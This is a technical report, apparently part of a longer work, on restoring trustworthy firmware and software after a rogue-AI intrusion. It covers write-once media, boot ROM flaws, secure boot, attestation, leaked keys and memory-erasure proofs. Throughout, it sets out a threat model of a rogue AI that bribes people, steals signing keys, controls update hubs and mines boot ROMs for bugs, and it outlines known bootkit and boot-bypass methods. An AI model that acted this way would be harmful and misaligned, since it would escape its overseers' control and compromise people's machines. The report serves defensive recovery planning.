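A factory moulds the data into a pressed disc, while a burner uses a laser to mark the dye in a write-once disc. The burner cannot remove those marks, but if the disc is left open, it can add a new list of files that hides the old one. Closing the disc when the data is burned prevents this.

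Rutkowska recommends write-once DVDs for carrying files to an isolated computer, because malware there cannot write stolen data back onto them. She adds that the DVD drive probably has its own processor and flash memory. A drive with altered firmware could return data that is not on the disc. Comparing the disc's contents as read by several drives of different makes and ages makes such tampering much harder to hide.

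USB sticks are a poor place for a reference copy. A stick's controller is a small computer that controls what data a PC receives when it reads a file, and in 2014 Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that an attacker could reprogram some controllers. If a stick has a write-protect switch, the same controller may enforce the protection. The slider on an SD card is even weaker, since it only signals the card reader not to write.

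Paper has no controller, but it holds very little. A current PC's firmware chip stores at least 16 megabytes, which would fill more than 8,000 pages if printed in hexadecimal at 4,000 characters a page. The 64-kilobyte firmware of an early PC would have filled 33. Paper is more practical for a bootstrap seed (a program short enough for people to inspect) or for hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly make a different file that gives the same number. One printed line can therefore authenticate a whole disc, provided a clean machine computes the disc's hash for comparison.

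### Chromebook recovery

Chromebooks, laptops that run Google's ChromeOS, combine protected firmware with recovery from removable media. The firmware chip has a write-protected part and a part that updates can change. The machine starts in recovery mode, from the protected part alone, if the owner holds down a particular set of keys or if it detects that its software is damaged. The owner plugs in a USB stick with a recovery image made on another computer. The protected code checks Google's signature on the image, using a key also stored in the protected part. If the signature is valid, the Chromebook starts from the stick and reinstalls ChromeOS on its internal storage.

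The other computer does not have to be clean, which is a great advantage when clean computers are scarce. The Chromebook will reject an image altered by that computer, unless the attacker has Google's signing key or exploits a bug in the protected code.

Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection* lists three ways Chromebooks have enforced write protection: a switch, a screw, and a security chip called Cr50. Someone has to remove the screw by hand, and the owner can see whether it is there. According to MrChromebox, the move to Cr50 came in 2017. Chromium's *Write protection* explains that a chip gives more flexible control and can restrict unlocking to the device's owner, and that Google writes all of the chip's firmware. Disconnecting the battery still disables write protection on many models with Cr50.

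The newer Ti50 security chip removes the battery method. According to MrChromebox, it also checks the protected firmware and the lock settings at every start. If either check fails, the chip stops the main processor from starting, even in recovery mode. A screw cannot detect a change that somebody made while it was out, but it has no firmware of its own. A Chromebook with a security chip is read-only in the strict sense only if no software can make the chip release the lock, and its owner has to trust Google on that.

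### A laptop that stores nothing

In 2015, Rutkowska proposed a laptop with no state, meaning that it retains no data when the power is off. An ordinary laptop stores state in the main firmware chip, the disk, the wireless cards and the embedded controller (a small processor that runs the keyboard and battery). Her design moves all of this state to a "trusted stick" that the owner carries.

In Rutkowska's design, the laptop has no firmware chip. The wires that would normally connect to that chip go to a socket for a removable stick. When the owner switches the laptop on, the processor fetches its first firmware from the stick, as does the embedded controller. The stick presents the firmware and operating system as read-only, and only a physical switch on the stick allows updates. The owner's files are in an encrypted, writable area. Rutkowska would also remove separate graphics chips, because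 they have their own flash memory, and would either leave out the internal disk or use one that loads its firmware from the stick.

After a widespread intrusion, the owner of such a laptop could switch it off, plug in a stick with clean firmware and software, and start again without opening the case. The old files might still contain something harmful. The stick would also have to be trustworthy, so Rutkowska wanted a simple, open design that many vendors, and ideally users themselves, could build. She treated the processor as stateless because it has no rewritable memory, but its maker could still have built in a backdoor.

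She also left two engineering questions open. A firmware chip must respond to the processor within very tight time limits, which an ordinary memory card probably could not meet. It was also unclear whether Intel's Management Engine, a separate processor inside Intel's chips, would run from firmware that it could not write to.

Hudson and collaborators largely answered the question about timing in 2019. Their device, spispy, uses a circuit board with configurable logic to imitate a firmware chip. At first its data arrived about 50 nanoseconds late, when the PC needed it within about 25. After they redesigned the memory access, laptops, desktops and a few servers started from it. Spispy is a research tool and does not protect the firmware.

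No stateless laptop has come out of this work. Qubes OS's *Toward a Reasonably Secure Laptop* (2017) reported that only one model had passed the project's basic compatibility certification, and that the manufacturer had stopped making it. According to a conference page from the firmware company 3mdeb (2024), Qubes had envisaged certifying a stateless laptop in 2019, but this "never happened".

Later work has concentrated on protecting ordinary PCs. Boot Security Mastery Conference's *Flashkeeper* (2026) describes a flexible circuit board that fits permanently on top of a PC's existing firmware chip. A simple version controls write protection, and a more complex one also checks the chip's contents. Neither version protects the disk or wireless card. People who handle sensitive files have long used a cruder approach. Young (2015), in *Understanding state can be important*, quotes the instructions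 for SecureDrop, a system newsrooms use to receive leaked documents. The instructions advise removing the internal drives and network hardware from the computer used to view the documents.

### Does a read-only start make a clean machine?

The case for starting from read-only memory or media has three premises:

1. The attacker could not write to the memory or medium.
2. Its contents were good when somebody made it.
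3. The machine really runs those contents.

It follows that the machine starts clean. Each premise can fail.

Rebuilding from read-only media assumes that the attacker could not write to it. Much of what is sold as read-only is really locked or signed flash, and an attacker might compromise the software that unlocks it. Accepting only mask ROM, burned fuses, flash whose write protection someone has tested, and closed discs addresses this problem. An attacker could still send someone to tamper with the hardware or substitute a disc. An AI that can persuade or pay people might manage this at a few important sites, but doing it in millions of homes would be far harder.

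Read-only memory can be trusted only if its contents were good when it was made. Code can be free of implants and still have bugs, and bugs in a boot ROM are permanent. The best-known case is checkm8, an attack on the boot ROM of Apple devices published in September 2019. A CERT Coordination Center notice by Hatleback, Dormann and Manion lists the affected chips as the A5 to A11, which covers iPhones from the 4S to the X. Only replacing the device guarantees a fix. The attack doesn't alter the ROM, although Malwarebytes' *New iOS exploit checkm8 allows permanent compromise of iPhones* (2019) had to correct that impression on the day it was published. The attacker must put the phone in its lowest-level recovery mode and connect it to a computer, and restarting the phone undoes the changes.

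These conditions offer less protection during a clean-up. An ordinary iPhone restore uses a different recovery mode, but the most thorough restore, which starts from the boot ROM, requires the owner to put the phone into this mode and connect it to a computer. If that computer is infected, it can attack the phone instead of restoring it, so these models need to be restored from a clean computer.

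Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that the company Paradigm Shift found a similar permanent flaw in newer iPhones, which it named usbliter8. The published attack needs physical access and a special circuit board, so an infected computer alone could not carry it out. The A14 and later chips appear to be safe from it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-34740 · Qualcomm · Snapdragon* (2026) records a boot ROM flaw in some older and mid-range Qualcomm chips. Exploiting it also requires physical access.

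Attackers can exploit some boot ROM flaws without physical access. *There's Another Hole In Your SoC* (Zhuravlev, 2022) reported such flaws in UNISOC chips, which are common in cheap Android phones. Malicious software that already had high privileges on the phone could use the flaws to install a lasting backdoor in the software that the ROM starts. The phone then starts compromised every time, even though the ROM itself is unchanged. A boot ROM bug is therefore most dangerous when data in the device's own storage can trigger it. Erasing that storage from outside, before the ROM reads it, removes the backdoor, but if the storage is soldered, replacing the phone is usually easier.

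AI has made such bugs easier to find. *MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that examines root-of-trust firmware and chip designs. Some agents look for flaws, another tries to refute each finding, and another writes a test to reproduce those that remain. The agents examined six targets from three open-source projects, including OpenTitan, which ships in Chromebooks. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs. Some of these may be duplicates, because 37 came from repeated scans of the same firmware. The definition of a bug also included missing safeguards that only a physical attack would exploit.

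Most of the 64 bugs were in firmware that an update can repair. At most 14 were in parts that nobody can change after manufacture, with nine in a target that included boot ROM code and five in a chip's circuit design. In a separate set of 34 bugs that maintainers fixed after the models' training ended, the system found 17 using Gemini 4 Argon and 10 using the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average cost of a scan with the full system ranged from about $8 to $180 across the six targets, depending on the model and the target.

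A rogue AI could run the same kind of search on every boot ROM it could obtain. Manufacturers can run it before they make the chips, and the maintainers of three root-of-trust code repositories already use MJOLNIR to check proposed changes. That helps future devices, but devices already in use keep their flaws. Since even the better model missed half of the known bugs, a scan that finds no bugs is weak evidence that a ROM has none.

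A clean disc doesn't help if altered firmware starts the computer and then changes the disc's software after it loads into memory. Write-protecting only the main firmware may not be enough either. When Hudson recorded what a PC reads from its flash chip, the PC read the Management Engine's firmware and an update to the processor's internal code before the main firmware.

Hudson and Peter Bosch also found that some PCs read parts of the chip twice, once to check the signature and again to run the code. A malicious chip could return the genuine code the first time and altered code the second. They used this to bypass Boot Guard, Intel's system for checking firmware at start-up. An attacker would have to fit a device inside the computer, which a remote AI could not do without help. Rewritable firmware is the more likely threat. The owner can counter it by writing and locking the whole chip from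 outside, unplugging every disk, and only then starting from the read-only disc. Even then, the owner has to assume that the processor and other chips are not malicious.

If all three premises hold, the machine is clean when it starts, though reinfection remains possible from then on.

### Choosing a cut-off date

A disc pressed after the intrusion began may carry the attacker's code, because the factory copies whatever the publisher sends it. If the disc is read-only, that code can't be removed from it. Recovery teams therefore need a cut-off date and should accept only media made before it as reference copies.

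The first known trace of an intrusion is a poor cut-off date for trusting backups, because the intrusion may have begun earlier. For Barracuda's email appliances, a cut-off at the date of discovery would have let in seven months of suspect backups. Logs can help to establish an earlier date, but the attackers may have altered them or, as on the Cisco firewalls, disabled logging.

A rogue AI also could not have tampered with anything before it existed. If its training began in March 2027, a disc sealed in February 2027 cannot contain its code. This cutoff depends on the accuracy of the developer's records, and an earlier model may have started the intrusion, so a cautious team would set the cutoff before any AI could plausibly have done it. Even that rules out only AI attackers, since intelligence services were planting firmware implants years earlier.

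The team also has to establish when a disc was made. File dates are worthless as evidence because any program can set them. A library's paper acquisition record, a sealed box with a receipt, or the cover disc of a dated magazine is much better evidence. The team can then compare newer copies with the old disc. If a download from last week is identical, bit for bit, to a disc that a library has held since 2023, it is as trustworthy as the disc. A few old discs held by unconnected institutions could be enough to verify millions of new copies.

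The drawback of an early cut-off is that old software lacks every later security fix. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) describes a flaw dating from April 2008 in EDK II, the open-source code from which most manufacturers build PC firmware. AI models at Google and Anthropic found it independently in 2026, and the project published its advisory that October. In December, manufacturers were still releasing corrected firmware, one PC model at a time. Firmware copies that contain the affected code and predate the fix are therefore vulnerable, whether they come from 2010 or 2025.

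The flaw lets an attacker run code on a machine while it boots over a network, if the attacker can reach the machine at that moment and knows its firmware version. Companies routinely boot machines this way when they reinstall many at once, and after a large intrusion they would do so constantly. They can avoid this risk by installing from discs with the network cable unplugged.

Old media are safest on computers that stay offline, where the software's known bugs matter much less. Such a computer can also be used to examine newer software before anyone trusts it. However, any fix for a recently discovered flaw was written after the cut-off, possibly on an infected computer. Programmers can read and judge a fix of a few lines in open-source code, but not an update of several hundred megabytes that the publisher supplies only in compiled form. For much commercial software, the team would therefore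 have to choose between known flaws and unverified fixes. Old installation discs may also lack drivers for new hardware, in which case the first clean machines would have to be old ones.

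## Checking firmware with signatures, measurements and reports

Most computers store their firmware in memory that software can rewrite, so after an incident the owner needs to check whether anyone has changed it. Four kinds of check, which people often confuse, can help. A valid digital signature shows that somebody with the signing key approved the code. A measurement is a hash of the code, which identifies it exactly but doesn't show whether it is safe. Attestation is a device's report to an outside verifier about what software it is running. A technician can also open the case and read the chip with separate equipment.

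| Check | What it shows | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the signing key approved this exact code | Only the right people can use the key, the checking code is unaltered, and the approved code has no serious bugs |
| Measurement | Which code this is, bit for bit | The code that computes the hash is unaltered, and a reference copy exists |
| Attestation | Which code a particular device measured at start-up | The device's key is still secret, plus everything a measurement takes for granted |
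| Reading from outside | What the chip contained at that moment | The equipment is clean, the chip returns its true contents, and a reference copy exists |

Reading the firmware chip from outside requires the least trust in the machine, but someone has to visit every machine to do it. The chip's contents also rarely match the manufacturer's file exactly, because the chip holds serial numbers and settings as well as code, so the technician has to compare the code separately.

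### Secure boot

Secure boot checks a signature at each handover. On a recent Intel PC with every check switched on, it works roughly like this:

1. Intel's Boot Guard hashes the manufacturer's public key, which is stored beside the main firmware. It compares the result with a hash that the manufacturer burned into fuses.
2. If the two match, Boot Guard uses the key to check the first part of the main firmware, and that part checks the rest.
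3. The main firmware reads the bootloader from the disk and consults two lists in the flash chip. It runs the bootloader only if the allowed list covers it and the banned list does not.
4. The bootloader checks the kernel's signature, and the kernel checks the drivers.

The "Secure Boot" setting that PC owners see applies from step 3 onward. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, any holder of a Key Exchange Key can change both lists. The Platform Key, one level up, controls the Key Exchange Keys. *PKfail*, a report by the firmware security company Binarly, calls it the "master key".

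Many PCs skip the first two steps. Shen and Qin (2026) note in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that the vast majority of motherboard makers leave AMD's counterpart to Boot Guard unconfigured. On such a PC, altered main firmware runs unchecked and can ignore the lists.

### Measured boot

Measured boot doesn't block anything. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and adds the hash to a register in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor. As Dave, Banerjee and Patel (2021), in *CARE*, explain, software cannot overwrite this register. It can only extend it, by a fixed rule:

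new register = H(old register || H(next component))

H is a hash function, and || joins two values end to end. The register starts at zero after each restart. For a machine that loads firmware F, bootloader B and kernel K, the final value is H(H(H(0 || H(F)) || H(B)) || H(K)).

Real hashes are usually 256 bits long. To keep the arithmetic readable, the following example uses two-digit hashes and replaces the outer H with a toy rule: multiply the old register by 7, add the component's hash, and keep the last two digits.

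| Stage | Genuine hash | Register | Hash with altered bootloader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | – | 00 | – | 00 |
| Main firmware | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Bootloader | 17 | 04 | 18 | 05 |
| Kernel | 85 | 13 | 85 | 20 |

The kernel is identical in both cases, but the register ends at 20 instead of 13 because the bootloader changed. Under the toy rule, an attacker could turn 20 back into 13 by loading an extra component with the hash 73. With a real hash function, nobody can feasibly find a component that produces a chosen result.

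The first measurement is the weak point. If altered main firmware measures itself, it can enter 41. The first hash therefore has to come from something the attacker could not change, which in Intel's design is the processor's internal code. The register also covers only what the machine loaded and measured, so its value stays the same if an attacker breaks into the running system an hour later.

### Attestation with a secret key

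Attestation lets somebody elsewhere check the register:

1. The verifier sends the device a fresh random number.
2. The TPM signs the random number and the register with a private key that is meant never to leave it.
3. The verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the TPM's maker. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
4. The verifier compares the register with the value that genuine software would produce.

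The last step requires a reference copy, because a verifier can't tell that a register value of 20 is wrong without knowing that it should be 13. Every legitimate update changes the final value, so a PC normally also sends a log of its components. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, confirms that the result matches the signed value, and looks up each component's hash. If an attacker edits the log, it no longer matches the register.

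A TPM is too expensive for many small devices. *The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) describes a cheaper industry standard called DICE. Each device has a permanent secret. At start-up, fixed code combines the secret with a hash of the first changeable program, using a one-way function. Before giving the result to that program as a key, the code blocks access to the secret until the next restart. An altered program receives a different key, so it cannot sign as the genuine one. A legitimate update to that program also changes the key, so Huber and colleagues added a way for the device to prove that it is the same device with newer software.

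An attacker can also avoid changing any measured code. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that malicious configuration data could exploit a bug in a genuine program at every start while leaving all the hashes correct.

### Firmware that repairs itself

A machine that fails its checks still needs repair. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-193) addresses this and sets out three duties, which appeared in a 2017 draft (Regenscheid, 2017). NIST released the final version in May 2018.

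- *Protection* means that the device accepts only authenticated firmware updates, or a local update that someone authorises in person.
- *Detection* means that the device checks its firmware and critical settings before using them. An attack on the firmware must not also disable the detector.
- *Recovery* means that the device can restore an authentic copy, ideally one with protection separate from that of the running firmware.

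The duties apply to each component, because a computer may contain tens or hundreds of programmable controllers. Regenscheid calls a computer resilient only if every component needed to start and run it meets all three duties, though a weak component may rely on a stronger one to help meet them. The draft also warns that restoring the firmware version the attacker exploited can lead to a cycle of attack and recovery, and that overwriting altered firmware may destroy evidence.

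PCs have versions of all three. *Signed Recovery*, a documentation page on the open-source PC firmware EDK II, lists signed updates for protection, Boot Guard for detection and a signed image for recovery. It also shows that the code for checking that image, and the list of keys the code accepts, are initially stored on the flash chip. An attacker who can rewrite that part of the chip can therefore compromise the recovery process too.

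Dave and colleagues put the recovery copy in read-only memory instead. Their prototype for small devices checks firmware in one-kilobyte pieces at start-up and replaces any altered piece from the ROM. With a test program of only 5.6 kilobytes, the checks lengthened start-up by about 8 percent. The ROM needed 968 bytes of recovery data for every kilobyte of flash, so a full backup takes nearly as much memory as the firmware. Restoring from the backup would also bring back any bug in the original.

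Huber and colleagues' system, Lazarus, can install newer software on cheap connected devices, such as sensors and traffic lights, even when an attacker fully controls their ordinary software. A timer restarts the device unless it keeps receiving signed tickets from a central server, the hub. Malware cannot forge a ticket because of the signature, and it cannot reuse an old one because each ticket includes a fresh random number from the device. If the hub's operators suspect that a device is compromised, they stop issuing it tickets, and it restarts within a set time whatever the malware does.

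Protected code runs first after the restart. It installs any waiting update that has a valid signature, then locks itself against changes. To start its normal software, the device needs another ticket, which the hub grants only if the device's attestation report is satisfactory. Without that ticket, the device runs a small program that downloads replacement software. This program handles data from the internet, so an attacker might compromise it too, and Lazarus therefore starts the timer before running it.

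Malware might also try to disable the device, for example by wearing out the flash with constant writes or by putting the device into a deep sleep that stops the timer. On a Lazarus device, only the protected code can access the flash and power controls, so it can limit writes and refuse sleep requests.

The prototype ran on an NXP microcontroller, in a class that costs from a few cents to a few dollars. The paper gives Lazarus's size as about 93 kilobytes, or 14 percent of the flash, although the components it lists add up to about 86. Lazarus also reserved 8 kilobytes of working memory. It added less than 1.5 seconds to startup with a valid ticket, and startup took under 16 seconds when there was a 58-kilobyte update to download and install. Fetching a ticket every minute used 0.8 percent of the processor's time, and fetching one every hour used 0.01 percent. These tests measured speed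 and resource use. The paper argues for Lazarus's security from its design, assuming that nobody compromises the hub.

This assumption is hard to accept after a rogue-AI incident. An AI that controlled the hub could use Lazarus to put its own software on every device. Cleaning the devices first would achieve nothing, so recovery would have to begin with the hub and its signing keys. If the internet were shut down, devices whose tickets expired would restart and wait for a hub they couldn't reach. Huber and colleagues suggest a safe mode with minimal functions for this case, and a city would want to confirm that its traffic lights had one before a shutdown.

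*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a design that doesn't need a hub. A separate timer restarts the controller, which reloads its software from read-only memory. With its network connection off, the controller then calculates how long an attacker with full control would need to cause physical damage, and schedules the next restart early enough to prevent it. The researchers tested this on a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse heating system. The method protects the equipment, but the attacker can return through the same bug after every restart.

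### Leaked keys, signed bugs and forged reports

Manufacturers have repeatedly lost control of the keys behind these checks. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes three leaks of private Boot Guard keys. In 2022 someone posted five keys in a public code repository, affecting 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. In 2023 a ransomware group published four more from the PC maker MSI, affecting 116 devices. In 2025 two keys turned up in a firmware update package for computers made by Clevo, and Matrosov and Pagani found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that relied on them.

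A leaked Boot Guard key is especially hard to replace because the machine's fuses hold a hash, burned in by the manufacturer, that ties the machine to its original keys. On affected machines, Boot Guard will accept firmware signed by anyone who has the leaked key. Devices with the keys leaked in 2022 and 2023 were still receiving firmware in 2025.

In the case known as PKfail, manufacturers shipped PCs with a test key as the Platform Key. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to PC makers, had labelled the key "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half of one such key leaked in 2023. Security Boulevard's *PKfail* (2024) reports that 813 products used untrusted test keys. Matrosov and Pagani put the share of affected firmware at around 10 percent, but by May 2025 they had found no affected device among that year's releases. The CERT Coordination Center advises owners to install updated firmware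 and points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key.

An attacker doesn't need a signing key if the vendor has already signed software with an exploitable bug. BlackLotus, the malware that installs itself on the bootloader's partition, went on sale for $5,000 in October 2022. According to ESET's analysis, *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (WeLiveSecurity, 2023), it could run on fully updated Windows 11 machines with Secure Boot switched on. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but the old boot files still had valid signatures and were not on the banned list, so BlackLotus brought its own copies of them. Its seller boasted that banning them was impossible because hundreds of bootloaders still in use had the flaw.

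Measured boot could have exposed the change. Windows can tie its disk encryption to the TPM's measurements, so an altered start-up brings up a recovery screen. BlackLotus avoided the recovery screen by suspending the encryption before it restarted the machine. A verifier with an independent record of the expected measurements would have had a better chance of noticing the change.

Matrosov and Pagani found that the banned list published by the UEFI Forum, the industry body for PC firmware, lacked entries that were in Microsoft's. Manufacturers that used the Forum's list left a known Secure Boot bypass open for more than six months.

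Attestation can fail if a device's secret leaks. AMD's EPYC server processors can protect a customer's virtual machine from the company that runs the server, and an attestation report identifies the version of the firmware that provides this protection. The processor signs the report with a key derived from both a permanent secret and the firmware version, which is supposed to prevent old, flawed firmware from being reported as a newer version.

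In 2026 Shen and Qin extracted the permanent secret from a Milan-generation EPYC processor using software alone. With this secret, an attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version. Installing an update doesn't restore trust in the reports, because the secret stays the same. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack relied on a vulnerability it had already disclosed, but this does little to help someone judge a report from a Milan server after an incident. The attack requires control of the server, which an AI that had taken over a data centre would already have. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so their work doesn't show that later processors have the same weakness.

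### If the attacker has the signing keys

A rogue AI that had broken into many manufacturers could hold more signing keys than any previous attacker. It could sign malicious firmware, and every machine that trusted those keys would accept it as genuine. Storing keys in hardware security modules, which sign files without revealing the key, is good practice but only partly solves this problem, because an AI in control of a manufacturer's release system could still have the module sign malicious firmware.

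Measurements are more useful here than signatures, because malicious firmware with a valid signature still has a different hash from every genuine release. If recovery teams have a trustworthy list of genuine hashes, they can ignore the signature.

The usual response to a stolen signing key is to revoke it. Devices then reject everything signed with that key, including the manufacturer's genuine firmware as well as the attacker's. Signature dates can't reliably distinguish the two, because whoever has the key can put any date on a signature. Banning individual files by their hashes leaves the genuine firmware usable, but it only blocks malicious files that somebody has found.

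Revocation can also block a rebuild from old discs. Microsoft warns that its revocations for the BlackLotus flaw remain even after the owner reformats the disk. A machine with these revocations will not start from older Windows discs that contain the banned boot files. Recovery teams would have to turn Secure Boot off on such machines, preferably offline, or reserve machines without the revocations. As of May 2026, a broader ban covering the 2011 certificate behind many existing Windows bootloaders was still to come, according to a customer's reading of the guidance on a Microsoft forum.

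Microsoft's older Secure Boot certificates began to expire in June 2026. PCs without the 2023 replacements still start normally, but they no longer receive updates to the Secure Boot revocation list or the Windows boot manager. To make such a PC reject a newly stolen key, its owner would have to install the new certificates or bypass the normal update process.

Someone also has to authorise the revocations and the new keys. If the AI has a Key Exchange Key, it can add its own software to the allowed list and put genuine bootloaders on the banned list. Recovery would then depend on a backup key that the manufacturer had kept offline, or on a technician at each machine. On many PCs, the technician can clear the Platform Key from the firmware's setup screen and install another, but altered firmware could fake that screen, so the technician would have to rewrite the firmware first.

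Regenscheid notes that fixing the keys in a device's key store makes them harder to tamper with, but prevents the manufacturer from replacing one that is stolen. Microchip's *Updatable Code Signature Verification Keys* describes chips that can switch to a new key and revoke the old one. This works well if the new key was generated and kept somewhere the attacker never reached.

A public log of firmware releases would make genuine versions easier to identify. Each time a manufacturer released firmware, it would add the firmware's hash to the log. The log can combine its entries by the same rule as measured boot, so altering or deleting an old entry changes the final value. In practice, logs arrange the hashes in a tree, which makes it quick to check a single entry. If independent institutions save the current value, or a newspaper prints it, nobody can later rewrite the log without being noticed.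 One value printed before the cut-off date would authenticate every earlier entry.

Firmware that the AI signed after that date would be missing from the authenticated part of the log, even if its signature was valid. Checking the log would not reveal malicious firmware that the manufacturer had unknowingly released and recorded earlier, or show that genuine firmware was free of bugs. Google already keeps such a log for its Pixel phones' system images. For PC makers that do not, dated copies of old updates in libraries, companies and download archives could partly substitute for one.

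### Parts with no reference copy

Many components have no reference firmware to compare a measurement with. The makers of disks, network cards, cameras and keyboard controllers often publish no firmware, or only encrypted update files that outsiders cannot match against a chip. NIST notes that owners may rarely or never update a device's firmware, so old updates may not exist either.

The obvious place to look for a clean copy of the firmware is the manufacturer's archive, provided that the AI didn't alter it. Otherwise, investigators could read the chips of many units of the same model. If 950 out of 1,000 network cards contain identical code and 50 differ, the 50 need a closer look. However, those 50 may only have an older version, and if the AI altered all 1,000 in the same way, the comparison won't show the change. A unit that has been in a sealed box since before the cut-off date is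 much better evidence. If no such unit exists, and the part can affect what the computer runs, replacing it may be the only reasonable choice.

Open designs reduce this problem because outsiders can inspect the source code and, with a reproducible build, make their own reference copy. OpenTitan, the design used in Chromebooks that the MJOLNIR agents examined, covers a complete security chip. Caliptra is a smaller open design that chip makers can build into processors and other data-centre chips.

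Caliptra does not cover all three of NIST's duties. According to Lattice Semiconductor's *Universal Platform Firmware Resiliency (PFR)*, it handles secure boot and attestation, and leaves updating, protection and recovery to other parts of the server. Lattice sells a chip for those jobs and has demonstrated it alongside several Caliptra devices. OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency*, part of an open specification, adopts all three duties. The Open Compute Project, through which cloud companies share hardware designs, warns against relying on attestation alone and requires server components to check firmware signatures themselves. These designs do not help most of the PCs, routers and disks now in use, because those devices do not contain them.

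## Proving a device clean without trusting anything stored in it

After a rogue-AI incident, a device's owner may have to assume that the AI could have altered every program in it and copied every key, including the one that signs attestation reports. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) points out that, in that case, cryptography cannot show whether the device is still compromised.

A device has a fixed amount of memory and a limited processor speed, even if an attacker has stolen its keys. An outside computer, the verifier, can give the device a task that fills all of its memory, or one that malware would measurably slow down.

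### Filling the memory

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) uses a device's limited memory to prove that the device has been erased. In the simplest protocol, the verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and the device stores them and sends them all back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit had no room for anything else, however sophisticated the malware.

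Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik shortened the reply. An ordinary hash would not do, because the device could compute it piece by piece as the data arrived, without storing anything. They use a keyed hash, whose result depends on a key as well as on the data, and they send the key last:

1. The verifier sends random data until it has filled the device's writable memory, apart from the space for the key.
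2. It sends the key, which is also random and at least 128 bits long.
3. The device computes the keyed hash of all the data and returns the result.
4. The verifier computes the same hash from its own copy and compares the two.
5. If they match, the verifier sends the new software.

If malware keeps *m* bytes for itself, the device is missing *m* bytes of the random data. The malware has to guess those 8*m* bits, and its chance of guessing them all is 2^(−8*m*).

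| Malware keeps | Bits to guess | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 8 | 1 in 256 |
| 4 bytes | 32 | About 1 in 4 billion |
| 16 bytes | 128 | About 1 in 3 × 10^38 |

The reply also has to be long enough to be hard to guess. Malware of any size would have a 1 in 4 billion chance of guessing a 32-bit reply. The short reply also relies on the keyed hash having no shortcut, an assumption the simplest protocol doesn't need.

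The test ensures that no malware remains in the memory it fills, but does not try to detect it. A device that gives the wrong answer may be infected or just faulty, and should not go back into service either way. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) calls erasure less ambitious than attestation but often equally effective.

The program that receives and hashes the data has to stay in memory while the data overwrites everything else, so Perito and Tsudik put it in read-only memory. The program also needs a few hundred bytes of working memory, which could hold a very small piece of malware. They suggest including that area in the hash, since its correct contents are predictable.

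Perito and Tsudik tried the protocol on a MicaZ, a battery-powered wireless sensor with about 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the data took about 59 seconds, and hashing it took 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the hash function. The prototype program occupied 14 to 21 kilobytes, too much to fit in the 4 kilobytes of flash that the sensor's processor can lock against software. Perito and Tsudik mention one-time programmable memory as an alternative.

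The paper also considers hashing only a random tenth of the memory to save time. If malware occupies 1 percent of the blocks, the paper's formula gives a 99.4 percent chance of catching it. (The paper gives 99.94 percent, apparently a slip.) But 1 percent of this sensor's memory is 6.5 kilobytes, and malware that fits into a single 128-byte block would escape about nine times in ten, so after a rogue-AI incident the verifier should check all of the memory.

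Erasure also has practical drawbacks. Karame and Li (2015), in *Secure erasure and code update in legacy sensors*, found that it uses considerable time and energy on older sensors. *ASSURED* (2018), a paper presenting a design for secure updates, notes that the device cannot keep its previous software to fall back on if the update fails. The verifier must also communicate with the device directly, so in a field of sensors that relay one another's messages, a technician would have to visit each one.

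### From kilobytes to terabytes

Filling one terabyte at 500 megabytes a second takes about 33 minutes, and reading it back for the hash takes about as long again. Real disks can be slower. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a one-terabyte drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second that slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. The random data also has to reach the device, which would take about 22 hours over a 100-megabit-per-second connection.

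Amodo Design avoided this transfer while looking for ways to verify what an AI data centre has been running. It used a method from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), in which the device generates the data itself from a short seed. Each value is a hash of earlier values, and the device keeps only those that would take many hashes to recompute. The verifier then asks for values at random locations and allows too little time to recompute them. The test server's processor could compute 40,900 hashes within the assumed one-millisecond limit, so the designers chose values that needed at least 65,536 hashes to recompute.

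Scaling up from tests gives an estimate of 43 minutes to erase the main and graphics memory of one compute tray in a GB200, a large Nvidia AI system. Including 15 terabytes of disks could take more than 24 hours. The method also doesn't erase everything. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, it erased just over 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of main memory, because the erasing software needed the rest. On larger systems, Amodo Design hopes to leave less than a gigabyte unerased. That may be tolerable when looking for a hidden AI model, but code that gives a rogue AI a foothold needs only a few kilobytes.

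The proof fails if the device has storage that the verifier does not know about. The verifier can fill the terabyte that a solid-state disk reports, but malware could survive in the disk's spare blocks or in its controller's firmware. To prove a whole computer clean, the verifier would have to test every such controller at the same time. Otherwise, malware could move from a part that had not yet been wiped to one that had.

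### Timing the answer

Timing-based checks leave the device's software in place. In SWATT, published in 2004, the verifier sends a random seed, and the device computes a checksum of its memory, reading it in an unpredictable order set by the seed. If malware has replaced some of the original code, it must intercept each read and, when a read would expose it, redirect that read to a copy of the original. Each interception takes a little time, and over many reads the delay becomes measurable. Pioneer, published a year later, applied a similar idea to ordinary computers.

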